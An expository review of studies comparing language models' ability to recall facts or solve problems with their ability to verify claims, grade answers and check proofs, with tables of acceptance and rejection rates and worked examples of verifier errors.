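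This early lead may be partly due to easy false claims. The false claims that Davidson and colleagues describe paired an invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria, and the models handled these about as well before the training as after it. So the models mainly learned to accept the true pairing. A harder test would have required them to distinguish Hoibalbali from another invented drug in the training data.

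The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts.

Finally, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on the original sentences rewritten with a new answer, such as a different drug that cures the disease. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. When asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences made the new answer more likely, but none stated that the old answer was no longer true. A disease can have two cures, so accepting both is not always inconsistent, but it would be for a fact such as who currently leads a company. Real news is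 much the same, since reports that name a new chief executive soon stop mentioning the old one.

### Accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods

A model in this state would score perfectly on a test that mixed current facts with claims about Hoibalbali and malaria. If the false claims were outdated answers instead, it would accept every claim, true or false, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, even though its knowledge was the same in both tests. A verifier that accepts any familiar claim does well when the false claims are unfamiliar, but it also accepts outdated facts and popular myths.

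Davidson and colleagues also tested six commercial models from early 2026, since replaced by newer ones, on real records from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. The false claims were close to the true values, such as an index value up to 2% off or a game score wrong by 1 to 10 points. The table gives averages over the three kinds of record.

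| Model | Facts recalled | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |

The models rank in the same order on recall, on rejecting false claims and on balanced accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that models that recall facts better also verify them better, at least when both tests cover the same facts. But there are only six models, from two developers, and the smaller ones are reduced versions of the larger ones, so general ability could explain the whole pattern. Nano also scores below chance, which ignorance alone cannot explain.

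Recognition can still be more useful than recall. GPT-5.4 recalled half of the scores of NBA games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim independently. It will accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and otherwise accept both or neither. Recognition has less of an advantage for well-covered facts, because models recall those well too. That may be why Song and colleagues, who tested finished models, found less to gain from verification on ordinary factual questions than in mathematics.

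If 10% of the claims are false, GPT-5.4's average rates give it a raw accuracy of 80%, while accepting every claim would score 90%. GPT-5.4 does better than accepting every claim only when more than about 22% of them are false. Someone who cares mostly about catching false claims might still want to use it, but would have to put up with many false alarms.

More reasoning did not improve recall, but it changed how readily some models accepted claims. At medium rather than low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted more true claims (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed in the opposite direction, accepting fewer true claims and rejecting more false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned inconsistently about lottery numbers it could not recall. In one case it accepted them because such prompts usually reproduce real records, and in another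 it rejected them because numbers so specific were probably an invented test. No model ever declined to verify lottery numbers, though some often declined to recall them.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the multi-verse state in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct rejection were about 40% lower for the nearby-week songs. This could mean that the models retain outdated facts, or only that they were unsure of the date. Songs from earlier and later weeks misled Gemini about equally often, which suggests it was unsure of the date. Songs from earlier weeks misled GPT-5.4 more often than songs from later weeks, as we would expect if it retained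 outdated facts.

### Grading answers to questions a model can answer

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models can be better at producing content than at understanding it. An early study, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), tested this idea by comparing how well models answered 905 trivia questions with how well they graded other models' answers to the same questions. The models graded without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and graded about 80% of the answers correctly. The figures were 79% and about 62% for GPT-3.5, and 66% and about 70% for Google's PaLM-2.

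Those averages mix questions the grader could answer with ones it could not. On the questions each grader had answered correctly, the counts that Oh and colleagues report give these rates:

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% |

PaLM-2 accepted five out of every six wrong answers to questions it had itself answered correctly. It still got the highest F1 score of the three graders (0.88), because F1 gives credit for accepting correct answers but not for rejecting wrong ones. Graders also accepted most correct answers from other models on questions they had got wrong themselves, which may reflect leniency more than knowledge.

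The models are long obsolete, and some of the wrong answers were rambling texts that would confuse many graders. Later work also makes the finding seem less contradictory. If models learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it, a model that can answer a question should normally accept the right answer too, as these graders mostly did. PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5 failed at rejecting wrong answers, and most of the newer commercial models were also worse at this than at accepting right ones.

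### When a source contradicts what a model knows

Studies of evidence-based checking seldom measure how well the same models answer questions without evidence, or how well they read. An exception is a November study by Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*. They first asked models questions about news events without a passage, to see which ones each could answer. They then repeated the questions with a short passage that supported either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. In the basic version, they told the models that the passage might be incorrect and to give the answer they believed if the passage conflicted with it. This tests checking, even though the model gives an answer and not a verdict, because a model that answers from a false passage has failed to reject it.

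Two of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, had nearly equal recall and reading scores but differed greatly in how often they accepted false information. On 1,825 questions about events before their training ended, GPT-4.1 Mini knew 60% of the answers and o4-mini 62%. With a true passage, they answered 84% and 86% correctly. With a false passage, GPT-4.1 Mini gave the planted answer 82% of the time and o4-mini 34%. Even if GPT-4.1 Mini gave the planted answer to every question it couldn't answer unaided, it must also have done so on about 70% of those it could. For o4-mini, that share is at most 54%. A likely reason for the difference is that o4-mini reasons before it answers. Another model wrote the passages and graded the answers, with no human check, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

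The models resisted planted answers better when they knew the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick gave the planted answer more than 90% of the time on questions they could not answer unaided, but the rates work out to about 63% and 70% on questions they could. The models knew at most a tenth of the answers about events that came after their training. On these questions, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer with 87% of true passages and the planted one with 92% of false passages. It could extract the answer very well but had no way to tell which passages were false. A reader who knows nothing about an event can reasonably trust a well-written news passage, and a person might have done no better.

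Lai and Huang then asked the models to verify first that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy. For events the models knew about, this raised the share of planted answers from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92% to 62%, mostly because it declined to answer.

The instruction to verify also made the passage the primary basis for the answer, which seems to have caused most of the harm. In another comparison, limited to recent events, five models gave more planted answers when told to prefer the passage without checking it, and somewhat fewer when also told to check it. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking.

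A different instruction undid most of the harm. When the researchers warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the models to trust their own knowledge over it, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to the verification prompt, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the basic version. Warnings about misleading charts helped much less, but in this test the models already had the right answer. If a fact has changed since training, trusting memory could lead a model to keep the outdated answer, a problem that old news events would hardly reveal.

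A false claim can also reach a model inside the user's question. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models directly about the positions of German political parties, and then asked questions that assumed a false position. In one, they asked whether voters resented the AfD party's opposition to permanent border controls in the EU, though the party supports them. Meta's Llama 3 replied that many voters were angry about the party's opposition. The models had considerable difficulty rejecting such false beliefs. Asking about the same fact both ways can show whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

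### Checking claims against sources

The ambulance claim comes from a test by Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Six models labelled 1,738 of them as supported, refuted or undecidable, first from memory and then with increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the three labels that runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing gets 0.31.

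GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60 when checking claims from memory, while four smaller open models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. When given the decisive passage, all six scored between 0.69 and 0.77. When they had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten web pages, the commercial models still scored about 0.70, but the open ones scored between 0.46 and 0.62. Giving verifiers the right passage therefore hides much of the difference between them. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

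The smaller models also did badly when they saw the whole answer that a claim came from. LLM-jp-4, one of the smaller models, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim, the date and the decisive passage. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and answer, it labelled 93% as supported, although they told it not to treat the answer as evidence. Only 929 of the claims were really supported, so it must have wrongly approved about 85% of the rest. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 fell only a little. The scores do not otherwise show how the models did on true and false claims separately.

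A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, deleted the sentences that a model had cited for its verdict and asked again. A model that relies on the evidence should then answer that it lacks enough information. On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o Mini was right 87% of the time at first. Scored against the original labels, it kept 45% of that accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after three more rounds.

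Some of these repeated verdicts were legitimate, because the text sometimes contained other evidence for them. That explanation fits the later rounds less well, and memory probably played a part. Ordinary training on fact-checking examples made the problem worse. It raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 83% to 96%, but the model kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. When Deng and colleagues also trained it on examples with the evidence removed, it was almost as accurate but kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is reading the text closely.

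The clearest separate results for true and false claims come from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They took the assumptions behind users' questions and asked models to check each one as a separate claim. One set covered general facts and the other cancer. Gemini 3 Flash, without extended reasoning, got these results:

| Claims | Evidence | False claims rejected | True claims accepted |
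|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 92% | 74% |
| General facts | Four retrieved passages | 95% | 68% |
| General facts | Web search | 94% | 76% |
| Cancer | None | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer | Four retrieved passages | 95% | 27% |
| Cancer | Web search | 96% | 31% |

Here the model was much too strict, while models that only had to answer the same kinds of questions rarely objected to a false assumption. Retrieved passages made Gemini reject slightly more false claims and considerably more true ones. Extended reasoning made it stricter still. With four passages, it accepted 53% of true general claims, down from 68% without extended reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reject what they cannot verify. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) also found a lean towards calling claims false, and suggests this is because one contradiction is enough to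 refute a claim, while confirming it may require evidence for every part.

Models are sometimes less strict with evidence. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) had GPT-5 check false claims about science against the studies they cited. Given a basic prompt and the full study, it labelled only 33% of the claims incorrect. Detailed fact-checking instructions raised this to 75%, but the test included no true claims, so the instructions may only have made the model more likely to reject any claim.

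Too much strictness is a problem in ordinary use, where most assumptions are true. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13 rested on a false assumption. If each question had one assumption and Gemini checked it from memory as accurately as it checked the general facts, it would object correctly to 12 of the 13 false assumptions and wrongly to about 23 of the 87 true ones. About two thirds of its objections would then be mistaken.

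## Solving problems and judging answers to them

Unlike a factual claim, a maths or logic problem usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a verifier can solve the problem itself and accept the candidate answer if it matches its own. Models often check this way without being told to.

The method fails when the verifier gets the problem wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags will match if he returns either of those two, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. When GPT-4o checked the solution, it wrongly assumed that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had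 moved, calculated the chance as 1/5 (even that assumption gives 1/6), and rejected the correct answer.

Suppose a verifier always checks an answer by solving the problem itself, and solves a share *q* of the problems correctly. It accepts a correct answer only when its own answer is correct, so its true positive rate is *q*. It rejects a wrong answer whenever its own answer is different. If a problem has many possible answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the true negative rate is close to 1 and balanced accuracy is about (1 + *q*) / 2. Better solvers would then be better checkers, and nearly all their mistakes would be rejecting correct answers.

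With only a few possible answers, this verifier can do worse than chance. If a question has three options and the verifier picks a wrong one, it accepts that answer and rejects the other two, including the right one. If candidates give the two wrong answers equally often, the TPR is 0% and the TNR is 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, the TNR would be about 89% and the balanced accuracy about 44%.

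### Harder problems bring more false rejections

The example of the two bags comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how closely real verifiers follow this pattern. The researchers took 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, and logic and reading. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones, each wrote 64 solutions to every problem. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 without an answer key. The sample had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions where possible. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it on average.

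As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, as we would expect if they check by solving the problem themselves. There was no clear trend in how often they rejected wrong solutions. To find out why correct solutions were rejected, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini read GPT-4o's written checks. On hard problems, GPT-4.1 Mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause, but they leave most false rejections unexplained unless GPT-4.1 Mini overlooked many mistakes.

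Some of the false rejections are open to dispute. One question lists a few facts, including that platypuses are mammals, and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", because the listed facts do not rule out a mammal being a reptile. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the correct answer to be "no", as many people would, and rejected a solution that answered "uncertain".

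Better solvers were generally better checkers. The link was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40–50% of the time. On these, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the share of problems a verifier could solve (correlation above 0.9). This is good evidence of a strong link even with only 15 models, although models from the same developer are not fully independent. In the test with web agents and charts, the corresponding correlation was about zero. Much of the difference is probably because a verifier can check a maths answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results, whereas reading a value off a chart does not reveal that the axis is inverted.

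The link was weaker on hard problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose with solving ability at first, then levelled off at about 65%. On hard logic and reading questions there was no link, and some verifiers scored below 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute those scores to verifiers re-solving questions that have few answer options, as in the three-option example.

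Re-solving alone does not explain why verification accuracy levels off. On one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. If they had verified only by re-solving, they would have scored about 80% and 70% respectively. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, so re-solving would have made both almost perfect verifiers, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. The comparison is rough, partly because two models can make the same mistake, but it suggests that some good solvers would judge better if they ignored the candidate's reasoning, solved the problem themselves and compared the answers.

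### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

In the experiment, verifiers often accepted wrong answers to open-ended problems, especially from strong generators. If they had only re-solved the problems, they would have rejected nearly all of these answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the strong generator's mistakes did not simply come from harder problems.

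One reason is that weak generators make mistakes that are visible without solving the problem. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the chance that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The correct answer is 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution, and any careful reader could have done the same just by noticing the contradiction.

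Strong generators more often make a wrong assumption or miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so a verifier that follows the argument step by step finds nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini to classify the errors and found that contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing final answers became rarer as generators got stronger. A verifier that re-solves the problem may also make the same mistake as the generator and take the agreement as confirmation. This may have made the 17% figure especially low, because both models in that comparison come from Alibaba's Qwen line. A larger share of strong generators' apparent errors may also be correct answers that were marked wrong.

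These differences affect how much a verifier can improve results by filtering out solutions it rejects. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma 2 9B before filtering. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. The strongest generators gained little from filtering, because GPT-4o accepted most of their mistakes. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped those generators much, so the two were almost equally useful as verifiers for them.

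All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far better at both solving and checking, so the exact rates are out of date. The patterns may last longer, because difficulty here is relative to what models can solve, and every model will find some problems at the edge of its ability. The researchers also tested two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. These also rejected more correct solutions on harder problems and missed more errors by stronger generators. Unlike the other verifiers, they got better at rejecting wrong solutions as problems became easier, perhaps because they could solve the problem properly before deciding.

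### Problems a model can solve but misjudges

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, even though a verifier could always solve the problem itself. This was true for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions.

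This bias towards acceptance is the opposite of what re-solving alone would produce. A likely explanation is that the candidate's solution influences the verifier. A model checking a finished solution may only judge whether each step looks reasonable, instead of finding each step itself as it would when solving the problem from scratch.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models choose the better of two answers to a problem and also solve the same problem on their own. The paper defines the solve-to-judge gap as the chance that a model chooses the wrong answer when it has solved the problem correctly. The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models tested. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model with the largest gap lost most of the advantage that knowing the answer should have given it.

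In one problem, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on the graph of *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting the values gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. But as a judge, it preferred an answer that halved the original *x*-coordinate and arrived at (2, 2), with a sum of 4. It praised that answer's steps and criticised the correct answer for using (8, 2), the point it had found when solving the problem.

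Some of the gap comes from inconsistent solving rather than a separate weakness in judging, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time, always judges by solving the problem again, and picks an answer at random when its own solution is wrong. It will misjudge 15% of the time, which is about the smallest gap that Sun and colleagues found. On multiple-choice questions, some of the "solved" problems will also be lucky guesses. That may help explain why Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 44.5% on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 33.7% on maths problems.

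To reduce the gap, they make the judge solve the problem before giving a verdict, and train it with equal rewards for a correct solution and a correct verdict. This reduced the average gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution increased it to 44.5%. The model apparently had to learn to base its verdict on its solution, not just to solve problems more often while judging.

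### Supplying a reference answer or a rubric

If a judge can't solve problems reliably, it can be given the right answers. When Sun and colleagues gave their judges the right answers, all of them reached about 95% accuracy, regardless of how well they could solve the problems themselves. For problems like these, the hard part of judging is evidently finding a reliable reference answer, not comparing other answers with it. Tests that supply the answer therefore can't show how well a verifier will do on problems that nobody has solved yet.

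Many tasks, such as building a financial model or writing a legal analysis, have no single right answer. The work can go wrong in many ways, and experts may disagree about which faults matter. A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, can help models grade such work. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that giving models explicit criteria improved their accuracy. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test on realistic financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between a model's grades and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627.

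Part of that increase may come from telling the judge what the expert was grading. Without a rubric, a judge might reward clear writing while the expert looks for formulas that others can verify and maintain. It could then score low because its standards differed, even if it saw every fault. Also, someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference. Even with the rubric, the model's correlation with the expert was much lower than the human graders' 0.965.

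*VADE* (2026) gave its judge both kinds of help, a reference analysis and a list of items to score for each task, along with the evidence. Two human reviewers, one with a background in finance and one in law, graded 60 answers with the same materials. The judge agreed with them on 96.7% of 632 items, but one that passed everything would have agreed on 92%, because the reviewers passed 581 of the items. The judge accepted 573 of those 581 items (99%), but even with the reference analysis and the list, it rejected only 38 of the 51 that the reviewers failed (75%).

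An answer passed only if every item passed, so disagreement about a single item could cause disagreement about the whole answer. The judge and the reviewers agreed on the overall result for 49 of the 60 answers (82%). The judge had passed half of these answers and failed the other half, so the agreement rate could differ in ordinary use, where the proportions of good and bad answers are different.

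### When the best solver is not the best critic

The link between solving and checking is also weaker when a verifier has to find faults in the reasoning as well as judge the final answer. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (2026), by Zhao, Yan and colleagues, models listened to recordings, answered questions about them and explained their reasoning. Eleven critic models then marked each step of the reasoning as right or wrong. Critics that were better at answering the questions were generally better at marking the steps, but the two rankings differed.

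Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was fairly good at answering questions but scored only 42.1 as a critic, where random verdicts would score 37.2. Two Gemma models were worse at answering but scored 49.7 and 50.5 as critics. These scores came from prompts that included worked examples of the task. Without the examples, one Gemma model fell to 38.1, below Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 41.1, while the other stayed ahead with 44.5. So one Gemma model's lead over Qwen2.5-Omni-7B depended on the examples, and it may reflect how well a model learns from examples more than how well it notices errors.

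The best critics were also good at answering. Two open models designed for reasoning, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, did well at both tasks. When models differ widely in ability, then, answering skill gives some indication of which will be good critics, but it is a poor way to choose between models of similar strength.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in text problems. Six models solved problems from eight benchmarks, and separately criticised and corrected other models' solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved best, averaging 67.6%, but came third at correcting others' work, with 58.7%. OpenAI's o1-mini came third at solving, with 59.3%, and first at correcting, with 65.6%.

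The solving score of o1-mini looks too low, though. It got only 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the other five got at least 86%. Reviewing its own answers raised its score to 87.5% on ARC and from 20.1% to 44.1% on college maths. Improvements that large on easy questions suggest that the marking missed many of its original answers, perhaps because of their format. As with Claude's chart-reading score, a marking problem can make a strong solver look weak at solving but unusually good at criticism.

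### How a test can create the link it measures

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model judges answers best on the problems it can solve itself, using questions such as how to calculate deferred tax on long-term assets. People labelled models' answers as correct or incorrect, or said they weren't sure. A model's performance as a grader depended significantly on whether it could answer the question itself, as we would expect if models grade answers by re-solving the problem.

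Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, reported what looks like even stronger evidence. They used 800 problems from ProcessBench, a set of maths problems with step-by-step solutions in which people have marked the earliest wrong step. Half came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and half from the harder MATH set. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each tried to solve the problems and, separately, to name the earliest wrong step in the solution provided or say that it had none. Their judgments of the provided solutions were right 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems they had solved correctly than on those they had not.

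| Model and problem set | Problems it solved | Problems it failed | Correct solutions | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% | 91.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% | 97.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% | 72.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% | 87.4% | 7.4% |

The table shows how often each model assessed a solution correctly, first according to whether it had solved the problem and then according to whether the solution was correct. The last two columns show that the models nearly always assessed correct solutions correctly but hardly ever did so for flawed ones. Their scores therefore depended mostly on how many of the solutions they received were correct. Easy problems are more likely to come with correct solutions, and models are also more likely to solve them, so the first two columns would show higher scores on solved problems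 even if solving a problem did nothing to help a model check it.

On MATH, the gap between GPT-5's scores on problems it solved and problems it failed could come entirely from a difference in how many of the solutions it judged were correct. Suppose it accepted 87.4% of correct solutions and found the error in 7.4% of flawed ones, whether or not it had solved the problem. If 79% of the solutions to solved problems were correct, and 21% of the solutions to failed ones, it would score about 70.5% and 24.6%, matching the table. Correct solutions must have been more common among the solved problems to some degree. GPT-5's overall scores imply that about 39% of all the MATH solutions were correct. If that share had been the same for solved and failed problems, GPT-5 could not have scored above about 54% on the solved problems, even by accepting every correct solution, yet it scored about 70.5%.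 Zhang and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the problems may affect both results.

These models scored very low on flawed solutions. Picking a step at random in a six-step solution would find the error 17% of the time, far more often than they did. The models may have output "no error" almost every time. They may also have numbered the steps from 1, while the answer key numbers them from 0.

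One of the published examples, on the tangent of 315°, points to a numbering problem. In the solution provided, sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, when it is the other way round. This error is listed as step 2 in the answer key. GPT-4 described the same error but called it step 3, which is correct if counting starts at 1, and got no credit. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to locate the error precisely. If such mismatches happened often, the models could have found many errors and still scored close to zero, while their scores on correct solutions would not have suffered. In another example, GPT-4 pointed to a different error, so numbering does not explain every miss.

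The solving scores look doubtful too. GPT-5 supposedly solved 30.5% of the MATH problems, while in Tang and colleagues' study the older GPT-4o solved 76.5% of a selection of MATH problems that left out the easiest ones. Marking errors probably put many problems that GPT-5 had solved into the "failed" group.

A better test would compare a model's TPR on problems it solved with its TPR on problems it failed, and do the same for TNR. If the model rejected flawed solutions more often when it could solve the problem, the mix of correct and flawed solutions could not explain the difference. In the trivia test by Oh and colleagues, separate rates like these showed that PaLM-2 was lenient.

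### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The tangent example also shows a weakness of checking a solution by re-solving the problem. The solution mixed up the signs of the sine and cosine, but the tangent is one divided by the other, so it still reached the correct answer, −1. A verifier that only compares this answer with its own would accept the solution and miss the error. That does no harm if the user only needs the number, but a student who learns the wrong rule from the solution will get the sine and cosine of other angles wrong.

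A verifier can also correctly reject a solution while misunderstanding what is wrong with it. Tang and colleagues had people review critiques from CriticBench, an earlier test that scored a critique only by whether its verdict was right. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those correct verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a poor critique.

In the same review, the reviewers rated 68% of critiques with correct verdicts as good, and 78% of critiques with wrong verdicts. It seems unlikely that a critique that reaches the wrong conclusion would usually be good, so the reviewers' standards may have been generous or unclear. The exact share of poor explanations is therefore uncertain, but the figures are no evidence that a correct verdict makes a good explanation more likely.

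Tang and colleagues measured the quality of critiques more directly by also asking the critic to write a corrected solution, then checking whether its final answer was right. About half of the original solutions were already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. On school maths problems, the six critics scored between 84.6% and 93.8%, so they repaired many wrong solutions and left most of the correct ones alone. On the harder GPQA questions, all six scored below 50% because they spoiled more solutions than they repaired. Qwen2.5-72B did worst, with 26.8%, although it solved 38.9% of the same questions from scratch.

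A critic can get around this method by ignoring the solution it is given and writing a new one. The researchers adjusted the prompt and added a check to prevent this, but a critic that works out its own answer while reading will still get credit for solving the problem. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the critic found the original mistake.

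## Writing proofs and checking proofs

Many mathematical problems state the conclusion in advance and ask for a proof. The verifier then has no final value to compare with its own, and the reasoning is all there is to check. Here is a short false proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even:

> An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, where *k* is a whole number. So the sum of two odd numbers is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 4*k* + 2 = 2(2*k* + 1), which is even.

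The conclusion is true and the algebra is right. The mistake is using the same *k* for both numbers, so the proof covers 7 + 7 but not 3 + 5. Asking what else the argument would prove helps a reader find this mistake, while knowing that the conclusion is true doesn't. Since 4*k* + 2 is never a multiple of 4, the same reasoning would show that two odd numbers never add up to a multiple of 4, but 1 + 3 = 4. A correct proof writes the numbers as 2*k* + 1 and 2*m* + 1, whose sum is 2(*k* + *m* + 1).

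Solving the problem again works well for checking answers but is of limited use for checking proofs. If a verifier writes its own proof, it establishes that the statement is true, which was probably assumed already. A difference between the two proofs doesn't indicate an error, because most theorems have many proofs. The verifier has to confirm every step of the candidate's proof, even if that proof uses an approach the verifier might never have used. It also has to detect omissions, such as a forgotten case, and determine whether a gap is a routine detail or the main difficulty of the problem.

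A model can get a problem's final answer right without giving a valid proof. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, examined the reasoning behind models' correct answers to competition problems. When they required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

### Checking one step at a time

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge each step of a difficult solution. It used 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions, most of them with no final answer to check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in separate steps, and expert annotators labelled the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. The first reading of a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

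A step counted as correct only if its calculations were right, it followed from what came before, and it used only theorems that applied. A step that relied on an earlier error counted as flawed even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

The verifiers saw the problem and the solution but not a reference solution. The table shows the results for six of the 29 verifiers that Pandit and colleagues tested. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two and the numbers of correct and flawed steps.

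| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | All steps judged correctly | Gain over accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% | 26 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 78% | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 17 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 13% | 55% | −3 points |

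The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. Llama 3.3 rejected only 79 of the 780 flawed steps. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general, much like the false proof about odd numbers. The annotators caught the error, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

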